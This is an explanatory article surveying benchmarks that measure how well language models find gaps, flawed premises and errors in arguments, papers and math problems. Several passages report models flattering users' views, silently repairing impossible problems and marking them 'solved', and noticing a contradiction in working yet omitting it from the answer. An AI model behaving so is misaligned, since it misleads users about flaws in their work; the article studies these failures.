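# How Reliably Language Models Find Gaps in Human Arguments and Causal Reasoning

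## What a critique of an argument has to find, and how its reliability is measured

A critique of an argument is a judgement of what is wrong with the argument or missing from it. Teachers critique essays, referees critique research papers, and safety engineers critique the case for running a plant. People increasingly give part of this work to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models' critiques are usually fluent and often long, but readers can tell little from fluency about whether a model found the real weakness, missed it or made one up. Researchers have therefore built tests that count these outcomes. The tests use terms from both logic and statistics.

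### Arguments and causal claims

In the argument "The pharmacy is closed on Sundays, so we can't get your prescription today," the first half is the premise, a claim that someone offers as a reason, and the second half is the conclusion. The word "so" marks the inference, the step from the premise to the conclusion. The conclusion follows only if today is Sunday and no other pharmacy that could fill the prescription is open. These are unstated premises, claims the argument needs but does not state. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. A gap is a place where the stated reasons do not support the conclusion without something more.

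Most ordinary arguments leave out many premises, often harmlessly, so a useful critique has to pick out only the missing premises that are both doubtful and important. Suppose someone says we can't buy medicine today because pharmacies close on Sundays. The argument assumes that today is Sunday, but everyone in the room knows that, so objecting to it wastes time. It also assumes that the hospital pharmacy across town is closed, which perhaps nobody has checked. Such omissions are common. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rebuild 3,175 arguments, from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and model-written text, as full lists of premises. By another model's count, about 41% of those premises were only implicit in the original arguments.

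Causal claims have gaps of their own. Suppose someone argues, "Schools that serve free breakfasts have higher test scores than schools that don't, so free breakfasts raise test scores." This argument depends on several causal links that it doesn't state. Pupils who would otherwise go hungry have to turn up and eat, eating has to help them concentrate, and concentrating has to help them learn. If the hungry pupils arrive too late for breakfast, the first link fails, regardless of whether food helps concentration.

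There may also be a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Well-funded schools can afford both breakfasts and smaller classes, so funding could produce the whole difference in scores. Breakfast attendance sheets would test the missing step, and comparing equally funded schools would help with the confounder. Each objection gives a reason why the stated evidence does not establish the claim, without proving the claim false.

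*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) models a research paper as a hierarchy of inferences in which results support conclusions and conclusions jointly support findings. A paper is unsound if any of those inferences fails, even when every number in it is correct.

### Four jobs that people confuse

A user who asks a model to "check my argument for gaps" may want it to find a gap that nobody has pointed to, confirm a gap the user already suspects, explain why a gap matters, or supply what would close it. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions, assembling 46 argumentation tasks. A good score on one task is weak evidence of how well a model does the others.

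When a user points at a step and asks whether it has a gap, the user has already done the searching. A fair test of confirmation has to include users who point at sound steps, because a model that always agreed would get a perfect score if users pointed only at real gaps. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its judgement towards what the user seems to want or believe, makes this kind of agreement more likely.

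Finding a gap unprompted is harder, partly because the model first has to consider that the text might be unsound. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, cite earlier tests in which models seldom objected to a flawed premise on their own and objected more often when told to check. Their experiment separates noticing a flaw from reporting it. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other differed in a single value or assumption that made the situation physically impossible, such as a load greater than the beam's collapse load. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be impossible, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

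Three recent models from Anthropic failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw somewhere, but in 11 of them the model had repaired the problem, answered the repaired version and marked the original "solved". A program reading only the status would have missed the flaw, though a person reading the whole reply would have learned of it. The measured detection rate also depends in part on the statuses the tester offers. When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" as an available status and a request to name the defect, three rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

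Explaining why a gap matters is a separate skill from finding it. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open-source models, includes MathErrataBench, a test in which 11 models looked for 717 known flaws in 200 mathematics preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of the flaws, but it both found the flaw and got its severity and type exactly right in only 42.0% of cases. Knowing the severity and type helps an author decide whether a flaw needs a one-line repair or a new proof.

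*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports on a public website where a model reviewed uploaded papers and users voted down 283 of its comments. A model sorted those comments by the likely reason for the downvote, classifying 109 as false, 49 as trivial, and 43 as demands for detail that the paper could reasonably leave out.

Ryu and colleagues explain that anyone can fill the gap in an argument by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". This makes the argument formally valid, meaning that its premises guarantee its conclusion, but in the pharmacy argument it adds no information about the pharmacy across town. Testers therefore need a separate standard for judging the premises a critique supplies. Ryu and colleagues ask whether the rebuilt argument represents the original accurately, includes every necessary premise and leaves out unnecessary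 ones.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Three rates describe how well a critic finds gaps. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real gaps that the critic finds. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the critic wrongly flags. Precision is the share of the critic's flags that point to real gaps. Readers of a critique care about precision. Unlike the other two rates, it also depends on how common real gaps are in the text.

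Suppose a long report contains 100 inferences, 20 of which have a gap. The critic finds 60% of the gaps and wrongly flags 10% of the sound inferences. It raises 12 true flags and 8 false ones, so its precision is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Of the 80 inferences it doesn't flag, 8 have a gap. Now suppose the same critic reviews a more careful report with only 5 gaps.

| | 20 gaps in 100 inferences | 5 gaps in 100 inferences |
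|---|---|---|
| Gaps found (60%) | 12 | 3 |
| Sound inferences flagged (10%) | 8 | 9.5 on average |
| Precision | 60% | 24% |
| Unflagged inferences that still have a gap | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 87.5 (about 2%) |

The critic has not changed, yet three out of four of its flags are now wrong. With $b$ for the share of inferences that have a gap (the base rate), $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the general relation is

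$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

When gaps are rare, the term with $f$ dominates. In the careful report, raising the detection rate to 100% increases precision only from 24% to 34%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 2% increases it to 61%. False alarms are therefore a bigger concern than misses for someone who wants help with polished work, but many published tests report only the misses.

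A detection rate can be almost meaningless without a false-positive rate. In Yang and Wang's experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems. It also rejected 14 of the 30 valid twins, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. Even among models that do check, higher detection tends to come with more false positives. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found this pattern in a test of legal citations, where no model combined a high detection rate on the hardest errors with a low false-positive rate.

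Running a model repeatedly on the same paper makes the problem worse. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that lists 10 possible issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance per reading of including the critical one. After ten readings, a person would have to sift through about 100 issues to find, on average, one critical error.

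It also matters whether a test scores whole papers or single claims. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three open models were given whole published articles and asked about "clear errors". The models claimed to find them in most of the articles, and one model did so in almost all. A spot check found that some claims were wrong, some were right but minor, and some were plausible. Similarly, *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a model-based checker that flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published AI papers. Nearly every paper may well contain a slip somewhere. If so, a critic that says a paper contains an error will nearly always be right, and a test has to score single claims or inferences to measure the critic's reliability.

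### Where the right answer comes from

Measuring any of the three rates requires knowing which inferences actually have gaps. Testers get that knowledge by planting errors, collecting errors that authors made on their own, or asking experts.

A planted error is a flaw that a tester deliberately puts into a sound text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 of them in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. This is the study's most relevant result for unstated premises, which are also missing from the text.

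The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble the errors people make. Litvak spread them evenly over categories of error, but nobody knows how often each category occurs in real papers. If the common errors are the ones models miss, a score of 71 overstates how well the model finds errors in practice. Some planted errors may also not be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* checked 40 of its own planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. A faultless critic could reasonably leave seven of the 40 unflagged and would score 82.5%.

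To count false alarms, testers can also run the critic on a clean copy, the same text without the planted errors. A clean copy still contains the original authors' own mistakes, so someone has to check each flag. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used clean copies of 30 recent preprints. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of the critic's flags that turn out to be clearly false, so its denominator differs from the one defined above. This rate can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. On the machine-learning papers in the set, more detailed instructions cut the false flags of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the reported rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

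A test built from real errors avoids the criticism that its errors are artificial. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. They began with about 27,000 reports that named a specific place in a paper. After removing reports that needed outside material to verify, older papers, and errors that the authors had not acknowledged, they had 83 papers with 91 errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes a similar selection, which excluded withdrawal notices too vague to use and errors, such as bugs in code, that a reader of the manuscript was unlikely to detect. In both cases, the remaining errors are ones that somebody noticed, that are visible in the manuscript, and that the authors acknowledged.

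Such a list is almost certainly incomplete, which is the main weakness of testing with natural errors. Son and colleagues treated their list as complete, so any flag outside it counted as false. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 21.1% on detection and 6.1% on precision. But 76 of the 83 papers have exactly one listed error, so a critic that found it and added nine correct objections would score 10% on precision. Based on case studies with experts, Son and colleagues thought unlisted errors were highly unlikely. However, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, records a true error outside the reference list and warns that precision calculated by matching is not the rate at which critiques are true. The 6.1% is therefore better read as a lower bound on the share of o3's objections that were correct.

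MathErrataBench takes its flaws mostly from corrections that authors made in later versions of their own preprints. It measures only detection and does not penalise extra flags, so a model can raise its score by reporting more issues. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported 2 to 7. Its roughly 3,000 reports covered 555 of the listed flaws, and nobody scored the other reports. On average, models found 53% of broken proof steps and 44% of missing or violated premises.

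For many arguments, researchers can't plant a known error or collect a later correction. For example, philosophers have not settled whether utilitarianism is true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies on expert ratings. Experts scored 951 critiques from 0 to 1 on measures such as how central the attacked point is to the argument and how far the attack succeeds. The weakness of this method is that experts disagree.

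### The expert ceiling and the model judge

Disagreement among experts limits the score that any critic can be expected to reach. This limit is called the expert ceiling. Suppose two experts judge whether inferences have gaps, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 82% of inferences (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). A perfect critic, marked against either expert, scores 90%, and a critic that scored 97% would be reproducing that expert's mistakes. Agreement between experts can therefore serve as an estimate of the ceiling, though the ceiling may be somewhat higher.

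Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement between raters with a loss, a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings, where 0 means the ratings are identical. On 209 critiques that two of the experts had both rated, one expert's loss against the other's first ratings was 0.139. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had a loss of 0.208 on the same comparison, so the expert's loss was about two thirds of the model's. The most common causes of large disagreements were different interpretations of the text and different views of how much detail a critique needs to refute anything. Both can easily arise in gap-finding, because whether an omission is a gap worth naming depends on what the reader takes for granted.

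Expert time is also expensive, and someone has to compare each free-text critique with the answer key. Most of these tests use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's critique, which makes thousands of comparisons affordable. Zubeldia and colleagues had three judges from different companies decide whether a review had caught a given planted error. The judges agreed at once on 93.5% of the 4,084 verdicts. This shows that they are consistent, but they could still make the same mistakes, and the researchers had humans check the verdicts for only one paper. Ryu and colleagues tested their judge more directly by having a human expert review 120 of its comparisons between rebuilt arguments. The expert found 89.2% of them correct.

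A critic's score depends on how strict the judge is. Jayaram and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in proofs or equations, with a judge that accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. A single call to the model found 55.2% of them. The increase from 21.1% a year earlier reflects better models, an easier marking rule and a different selection of errors, in unknown proportions. Mistaken credit inflates low scores most. If a judge wrongly credits 5% of misses, a critic that finds 60% of gaps appears to find 62%, while one that finds 2% appears to find about 7%. A judge may also favour models from its own developer. MathErrataBench uses an OpenAI model to mark a group of models that includes two others from OpenAI, and *K2-Horizon* says that nobody has measured whether this helps them.

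Dycke and Gurevych avoid the matching step by comparing automatic reviews of a sound paper with reviews of the same paper after an edit has broken its logic. They check whether the later reviews have lower scores, a harsher tone or more attention to soundness. This method allows for reviewers not mentioning everything, but it cannot show whether a review named the flaw.

Judges can more easily match a critique to a known error than decide whether an unlisted flag is true. The second task requires them to do the same job the critic is being tested on, with much the same abilities. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem for some kinds of flag by checking disputed numbers with code and disputed equations with algebra software, and by giving the judges the cited papers to read. Software can't check whether a missing premise is doubtful enough to matter, so experts have to review those flags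 by hand, as Litvak concludes they must for precision in general.

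## Supplying the premises an argument leaves out

Logic teachers have a standard exercise for finding unstated premises, called argument reconstruction. Students write out an argument so fully that the conclusion follows by logic alone, then note which premises they had to add. Ryu and colleagues automated this exercise with a system called GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction), which produced the 3,175 reconstructed arguments in their dataset, Arguinas.

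### How GAAR rebuilds an argument

GAAR combines a language model with a logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas is consistent. Ryu and colleagues illustrate its six stages with a short argument about abortion. The premises are that we allow contraception, that abortion is no different in effect because it also prevents a potential human being from developing, and that the analogy is even closer with the morning-after pill. The conclusion is that we should allow abortion.

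The model first looks for fallacies, and in this argument it reported a false equivalence. It then lists the argument's premises and adds any others the conclusion needs, using descriptions of common argument types such as analogy and generalisation. Here it added two premises. The first is that preventing the development of a potential human being is the morally relevant property. The second is that if two practices share that property and we allow one, we should allow the other.

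In the third stage the model translates every premise into formal logic. The first added premise becomes

$$\forall x\,[P(x) \rightarrow M(x)],$$

which reads "anything that prevents the development of a potential human being has the morally relevant property". The solver then checks validity. It assumes that all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and if that combination is contradictory, the conclusion follows. If the argument is invalid, the model has to try again. If it is valid, the solver finds every minimal set of premises that proves the conclusion and deletes any premise that appears in none of them. In the abortion argument it deleted the remark about the morning-after pill. The author did make that remark, and some readers may find it the most persuasive part, but the proof works without it.

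In the fifth stage, the model translates the remaining formulas back into English, which shows what the solver has proved. Finally, a model judge checks the result against the original for accuracy, completeness (no necessary premise is missing) and parsimony (no premise is unnecessary). The judge rejected the first attempt as inaccurate, partly because the added premises covered anything that prevents a potential human being, including celibacy. The model then narrowed them to the accepted version: if contraception and abortion both prevent the development of a potential human being, they are relevantly similar in that respect; and if they are relevantly similar in that respect and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.

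The accepted premises are closer to the author's words but less useful to a critic, because together they mean only that if the stated premises are true, we should allow abortion. The rejected version was a general principle, which a critic could test against other practices.

### What GAAR's scores measure

Using arguments from a test set of 241, Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with AAR, an earlier system for peer-review comments, and with models that were simply prompted to reconstruct the argument. The last column shows how often a model judge rated a method's reconstruction as more faithful than GAAR's, excluding ties.

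| Method | Valid reconstructions | Wins against GAAR on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR | 100% | – |

GAAR's perfect validity score follows from its design, since it revises each argument until the solver accepts it, except when the argument commits a formal fallacy (an error in logical form). On faithfulness it clearly beat AAR, which recast 80.6% of inductive arguments as deductive ones. Its advantage over a plain prompt is much smaller. The fairest comparison is with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, the model GAAR runs on, which won 44.6% of the time against GAAR. GPT-5.2 won 48.8%, and with 241 arguments, that small a difference from an even split could easily be chance.

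Removing the completeness check, which covers missing premises, made little difference. The system without it still won 47.5% of its comparisons with the full system. The solver had probably already caused most of the missing premises to be added, because the arguments would have been invalid without them.

The scores also depend on what counts as faithful, and Ryu and colleagues used two standards. They instructed GAAR's internal judge to prefer the strongest sensible reading and to keep premises that bridge a step. But the judge that produced the scores was told to penalise a bridging premise that repairs a gap in the original, and to accept one only if the author clearly implied it. Someone who wants an argument checked needs to know whether the author took an omitted premise for granted or left a hole in the reasoning, and the solver can't determine which.

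In one example, Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 plant an appeal to authority in an argument against compulsory vaccination. The planted passage's premise is that Anthony Fauci, the American immunologist, has said that a free society can't force people into medical procedures, and its conclusion is that we should reject mandates. GAAR supplied the missing premise that if Fauci says this, we should reject mandates. The step is now valid and its weak point is explicit, but the reader still has to notice that the new premise is bad.

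Training models to reconstruct arguments seems to help them with related tasks. Ryu and colleagues trained small models on Arguinas before training them on seven other argument tasks. In one of these, the model picks which of two premises connects a reason to a claim. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, an open model, rose from 86.5% to 90.8% on this task. However, the researchers left fallacious arguments out of the training data because including them lowered the scores. They attribute the drop to the other tasks' arguments, which mostly contain no fallacies. The gains are therefore only weak evidence that this training helps models find gaps in bad arguments.

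### Letting a solver test the proposed premises

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, tested whether a proposed premise makes the claim follow, not whether the author meant it. They gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, and it wrote one, two or three short statements leading from one to the other. For comparison, it also wrote statements that did not lead to the claim. A parser turned each sentence into a graph of who did what, and a second program turned the graphs into logical formulas. Because people seldom word two sentences identically, the pipeline treated parts of formulas as the same if their meanings were similar enough on a numerical measure. "Tiger move" in a claim could match "tiger walk" in a premise. A solver then tested whether the premises entailed the claim.

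Feng and Hunter used two existing datasets, one of short stories with a missing event (ANLI) and one of arguments with a missing premise (ARCT). For each setting, the table shows how often the pipeline found that the claim followed, out of 250 cases where it should have.

| Added premises | Stories (ANLI) | Arguments (ARCT) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
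| One generated statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated statements | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek's much better results may not mean that its premises are better than the ones in the datasets. The pipeline found that the claim followed in almost half of the stories with nothing added, and adding the correct premise barely changed that. DeepSeek had seen the claim when it wrote its statements, so they probably share more of the claim's wording, and each extra statement gives the pipeline more to match.

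A second test included equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful statements. Feng and Hunter scored it with F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number. The best F1 for recognising that a claim followed was 0.67 on the stories and 0.58 on the arguments. A program that always answered "it follows" would score 0.67. The pipeline did somewhat better at recognising that a claim didn't follow, scoring 0.75 on the stories and 0.72 on the arguments.

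### Several premises can close the same gap

Even a perfect solver would accept too much. Suppose a councillor argues, "The new cycle lane carries only 200 riders a day, so the town should remove it." Each of these additions makes the conclusion follow:

1. The town should remove any cycle lane that carries fewer than 500 riders a day.
2. A car lane in the same space would carry 2,000 people a day, and the town should give road space to whichever use carries more people.
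3. The town promised to remove the lane if it carried fewer than 300 riders a day, and the town should keep its promise.
4. If the new cycle lane carries only 200 riders a day, the town should remove it.

These added premises call for different objections. A quiet lane that keeps schoolchildren safe is a counterexample to the 500-rider rule. Checking the claim about the car lane requires a traffic count, and checking the claim about the promise requires the council's minutes. A councillor who was thinking of the promise could fairly ignore even a well-argued critique of the 500-rider rule. All four reconstructions are valid, and the councillor's sentence alone doesn't show which one the councillor meant.

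The fourth addition is the all-purpose premise "if the premises, then the conclusion". Write $r$ for the stated premise, $c$ for the conclusion and $X$ for whatever someone adds. A basic result in logic, the deduction theorem, says that

$$\text{if } \{r\} \cup X \vdash c, \text{ then } X \vdash (r \rightarrow c),$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". Anything that closes the gap therefore implies "if $r$, then $c$", which makes this conditional the weakest premise that will do the job. It is true whenever a better addition is true, and it never generalises beyond the case at hand. A judge that penalises over-general premises, as GAAR's does, will therefore tend to push reconstructions towards this uninformative premise, as happened with the abortion argument.

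It is hard to score a model on the premises it supplies because many different additions can be valid. If the answer key lists the council's promise, a strict comparison marks the model wrong for suggesting the traffic premise. A solver would accept all four additions, including the empty one. Offering two candidates, as ARCT does, avoids both problems, but it only tests whether a model can recognise a good premise, not whether it can supply one. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that an argument may have several faithful reconstructions and that training on a single one may not be the best method. Their suggested alternative needs an evaluator that can reliably judge any reconstruction, which they leave to future work.

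In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models diagram 42 short textbook arguments, including their unstated premises. Two annotators, who could accept readings that differed from the textbook's, scored the unstated premises 2.86 out of 3 on average and gave identical scores 95% of the time. The models' additions to these short, clear arguments were thus nearly always acceptable. But the annotators rated whether premises were adequate, missing or redundant, not whether they were doubtful, and Pirozelli and colleagues warn that some additions are trivial. The diagrams also varied considerably between runs, so a user who asks twice may get different premises. A critic can avoid guessing at premises by asking the author critical questions, such as "What would replace the lane?"

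### Objecting without being asked

All of these systems were told to supply missing premises. People who ask a model for help usually don't give that instruction, and they may not suspect that anything is missing. Researchers have studied this situation mostly with mathematics problems, where they can remove a number or insert a contradiction and know exactly what is wrong.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCBench, a test of 1,200 flawed problems, with 100 for each combination of three difficulty levels and four kinds of flaw. In some problems a new premise contradicts an existing one, and in others a false inference contradicts the premises it supposedly follows from. The rest come with a faulty worked solution, and the model has to either continue it or answer a related question about it. Fifteen models received each problem twice, once with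 an instruction to check for errors and once without. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether the replies pointed out the flaw.

| Model | Flaws reported without the instruction | Flaws reported with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

The results for o4-mini show that a model able to find most of the flaws may still report almost none of them. Models did best on direct contradictions and worst when they had to continue a faulty solution. They also reported fewer flaws in harder problems. Without being told to check, DeepSeek-V3 reported about 48% of flaws at the easiest level and 29% at the hardest. PCBench uses the intact problems only to compare the length of replies, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the instruction to check would cause.

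In one case, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers, found a contradiction in a problem but left it out of its final answer. The problem stated both that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, and that she used 182 yards. R1 noted the contradiction in its working and repeatedly rechecked the numbers. It then guessed that the fraction was a distraction and based its final answer on 182 yards.

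Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied missing premises, which are closer to the gaps in ordinary arguments. They removed a necessary number from 582 school problems and a necessary premise from 58 competition problems. They also swapped the questions of 300 simple problems, so a story about cookies might end with a question about pencils, and generated 50 formulas with undefined variables. They counted a reply as successful if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

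GPT-4o succeeded on 96.3% of the swapped questions, where the mismatch is obvious, but on only 46.9% of the school problems. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 16.5% of the school problems, and its replies to them were over 2.5 times as long as its replies to the intact versions. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had the highest rate on the school problems at 55.7%, so longer reasoning didn't always go with worse results. False alarms were rare, with GPT-4o wrongly declining 0.5% of the intact school problems and R1 0.2%.

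In 95.5% of the school problems with a missing number, R1's working included doubt about whether the problem could be solved, on average by the second step. Some of this doubt may be habitual rather than a response to the missing number, so R1 may have noticed the gap less often than the figure suggests. R1 often writes "wait" and "check" while solving intact problems too, and Fan and colleagues give no matching figure for those.

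The measure of success is also strict, because a reply such as "assuming she bought twelve, the answer is 36" counts as a failure even though it identifies the missing premise. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a test of 274 problems that distinguishes silently invented premises from stated assumptions, refusals, conditional answers and requests for the missing premise. For someone checking an argument, a conditional answer is often more useful than a refusal because it shows exactly what the conclusion depends on.

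Training can make models more or less likely to decline a problem that is missing information. When Fan and colleagues trained a small model on just 50 of R1's replies to the undefined formulas, it wrote longer answers and declined fewer of the unsolvable problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a training method called Judge-Then-Solve. After this training, models that had detected missing information declined to give a definite answer nearly 100% of the time.

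These tests use exercises rather than arguments people have made. Nobody can guess a deleted number, but readers correctly fill in most of what an essay leaves out. A model that accepts an essay's unstated premise may be making the same reasonable assumption as those readers. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models withhold objections than evidence of how often they miss gaps in essays.

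### Results for 2026 models

Newer models still miss many flawed premises. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests for recommendations that contained a flawed premise. Without prompting, the models detected 51.5% of the flaws on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected 60.0%. Most models that detected a flaw could also locate it, so detection remained the main weakness.

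Differences between developers can be much larger than this. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench has 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. In a May 2026 result on Gostev's project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Giving models more reasoning time didn't reliably help. However, every question is nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

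People more often state a doubtful premise as if it were settled than leave an obvious gap in an argument, and this may make the problem harder for models to catch. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that small open models flagged a missing fact up to 42 percentage points less often when the prompt asserted it than when the prompt asked about it. For Google's Gemma-4-E2B, the rate on reading-comprehension questions fell from 94.7% to 52.7%. Two Qwen models flagged nearly everything on those questions either way, so those results can't show whether assertion affects them. If larger models respond as Gemma did, they will object less often to a doubtful premise stated confidently than to an obvious gap.

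## Critical questions about debate speeches

A critic who can't tell which premise a speaker left out can ask instead of guessing. Philosophers call questions that probe an argument this way critical questions. Douglas Walton, Christopher Reed and Fabrizio Macagno collected many of them in their 2008 book *Argumentation Schemes*. An argumentation scheme is a template for a common type of everyday argument, such as one from analogy, from cause to effect or from expert opinion. These arguments are defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion until someone finds a reason not to. Each scheme therefore comes with a list of questions about how arguments of that type usually fail.

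### Questioning an expert's word

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates the scheme for expert opinion with the argument that you don't need sunscreen today because a Dr. Smith says it isn't necessary in May. The table lists some of the questions this argument raises, each with an invented answer that would weaken the argument.

| What the scheme asks about | The question here | A damaging answer |
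|---|---|---|
| The expert's field | Is Dr. Smith an expert in skin care? | Dr. Smith is a dentist. |
| The exact claim | What were Dr. Smith's literal words? | "You can skip it in May if you stay indoors." |
| Other experts | Do other experts in skin care agree? | Most recommend sunscreen in May. |
| Trustworthiness | Might Dr. Smith be biased? | Dr. Smith owns a tanning salon. |
| Evidence | Does the claim fit what is known about the sun in May? | The midday sun is as high in mid-May as in late July. |

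Each question tests an unstated premise, such as that Dr. Smith knows about skin. Asking also takes less knowledge than objecting, since a model that has never heard of Dr. Smith can still ask about the doctor's field. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) originally proposed the task for language models for this reason, because their knowledge goes out of date and they sometimes make up facts.

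A critic also claims less by asking a question than by raising an objection. A good critical question identifies a place where the argument could fail, but does not show that it does. If Dr. Smith turns out to be a leading dermatologist, the argument had no gap there, but the question about the doctor's field was still fair.

### Five thousand labelled questions

The 2025 benchmark contains 220 passages in which people argue about politics, morality or airline policies. 98 come from the 2016 US election debates and 25 from the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. The other 97 are written online comments, so only a little over half of the passages are speeches. The passages average about 740 characters, the length of a long paragraph.

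Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 4,976 questions about these passages, roughly 22 for each, by filling in Walton's templates and prompting Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation then labelled each question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if the question was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it couldn't.

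One *Moral Maze* speaker argued that money had stopped flowing into industry because that form of capitalism wasn't producing enough surplus. A useful question was whether anything else could explain where the money went. An unhelpful one was how the speaker defined "the developed world". An invalid one was whether the argument supported socialist policies, a topic the speaker hadn't raised. Across the dataset, 61% of the questions were useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid.

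The annotators' agreement, measured on 250 questions after several revisions of the guidelines, was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the annotators used the three labels in the same proportions as in the whole dataset, $p_e$ was about 45%, and a kappa of 0.54 means that they agreed on about three questions in four. Such disagreement sets a low expert ceiling for a model that has to label other people's questions. It limits a model that writes its own questions less, because the model can stick to ones that nearly every annotator would call useful.

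### Scoring against reference questions

In the test, a model writes three questions about each of 34 passages, and its score is the share that are useful. A program compares each new question with labelled reference questions for the same passage. It turns every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar reference. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the new question takes that reference's label. Otherwise the program marks it "not able to evaluate". In another version of the test, a language model looks for a reference that asks for the same information.

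Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 with three such scoring methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 56.7%, followed by o4-mini with 54.1% and GPT-4o with 53.7%. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, 41.8%. The test passages are harder than the rest of the dataset, and only 43% of their reference questions are useful. Picking reference questions at random would therefore score about 43%, only 14 points below the best model.

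The score is closer to precision than to a detection rate. Three useful questions about side issues earn full marks even if the speaker's main inference fails and none of the questions mentions it. A model can also score well by following a formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's questions were among the least varied, and many asked what evidence supports some claim in the passage. Two Qwen models relied on similar templates for half their questions but scored lower, because Claude was better at choosing which claims to ask about. Choosing claims well takes skill, but asking for evidence doesn't require a model to work out why the evidence already given falls short.

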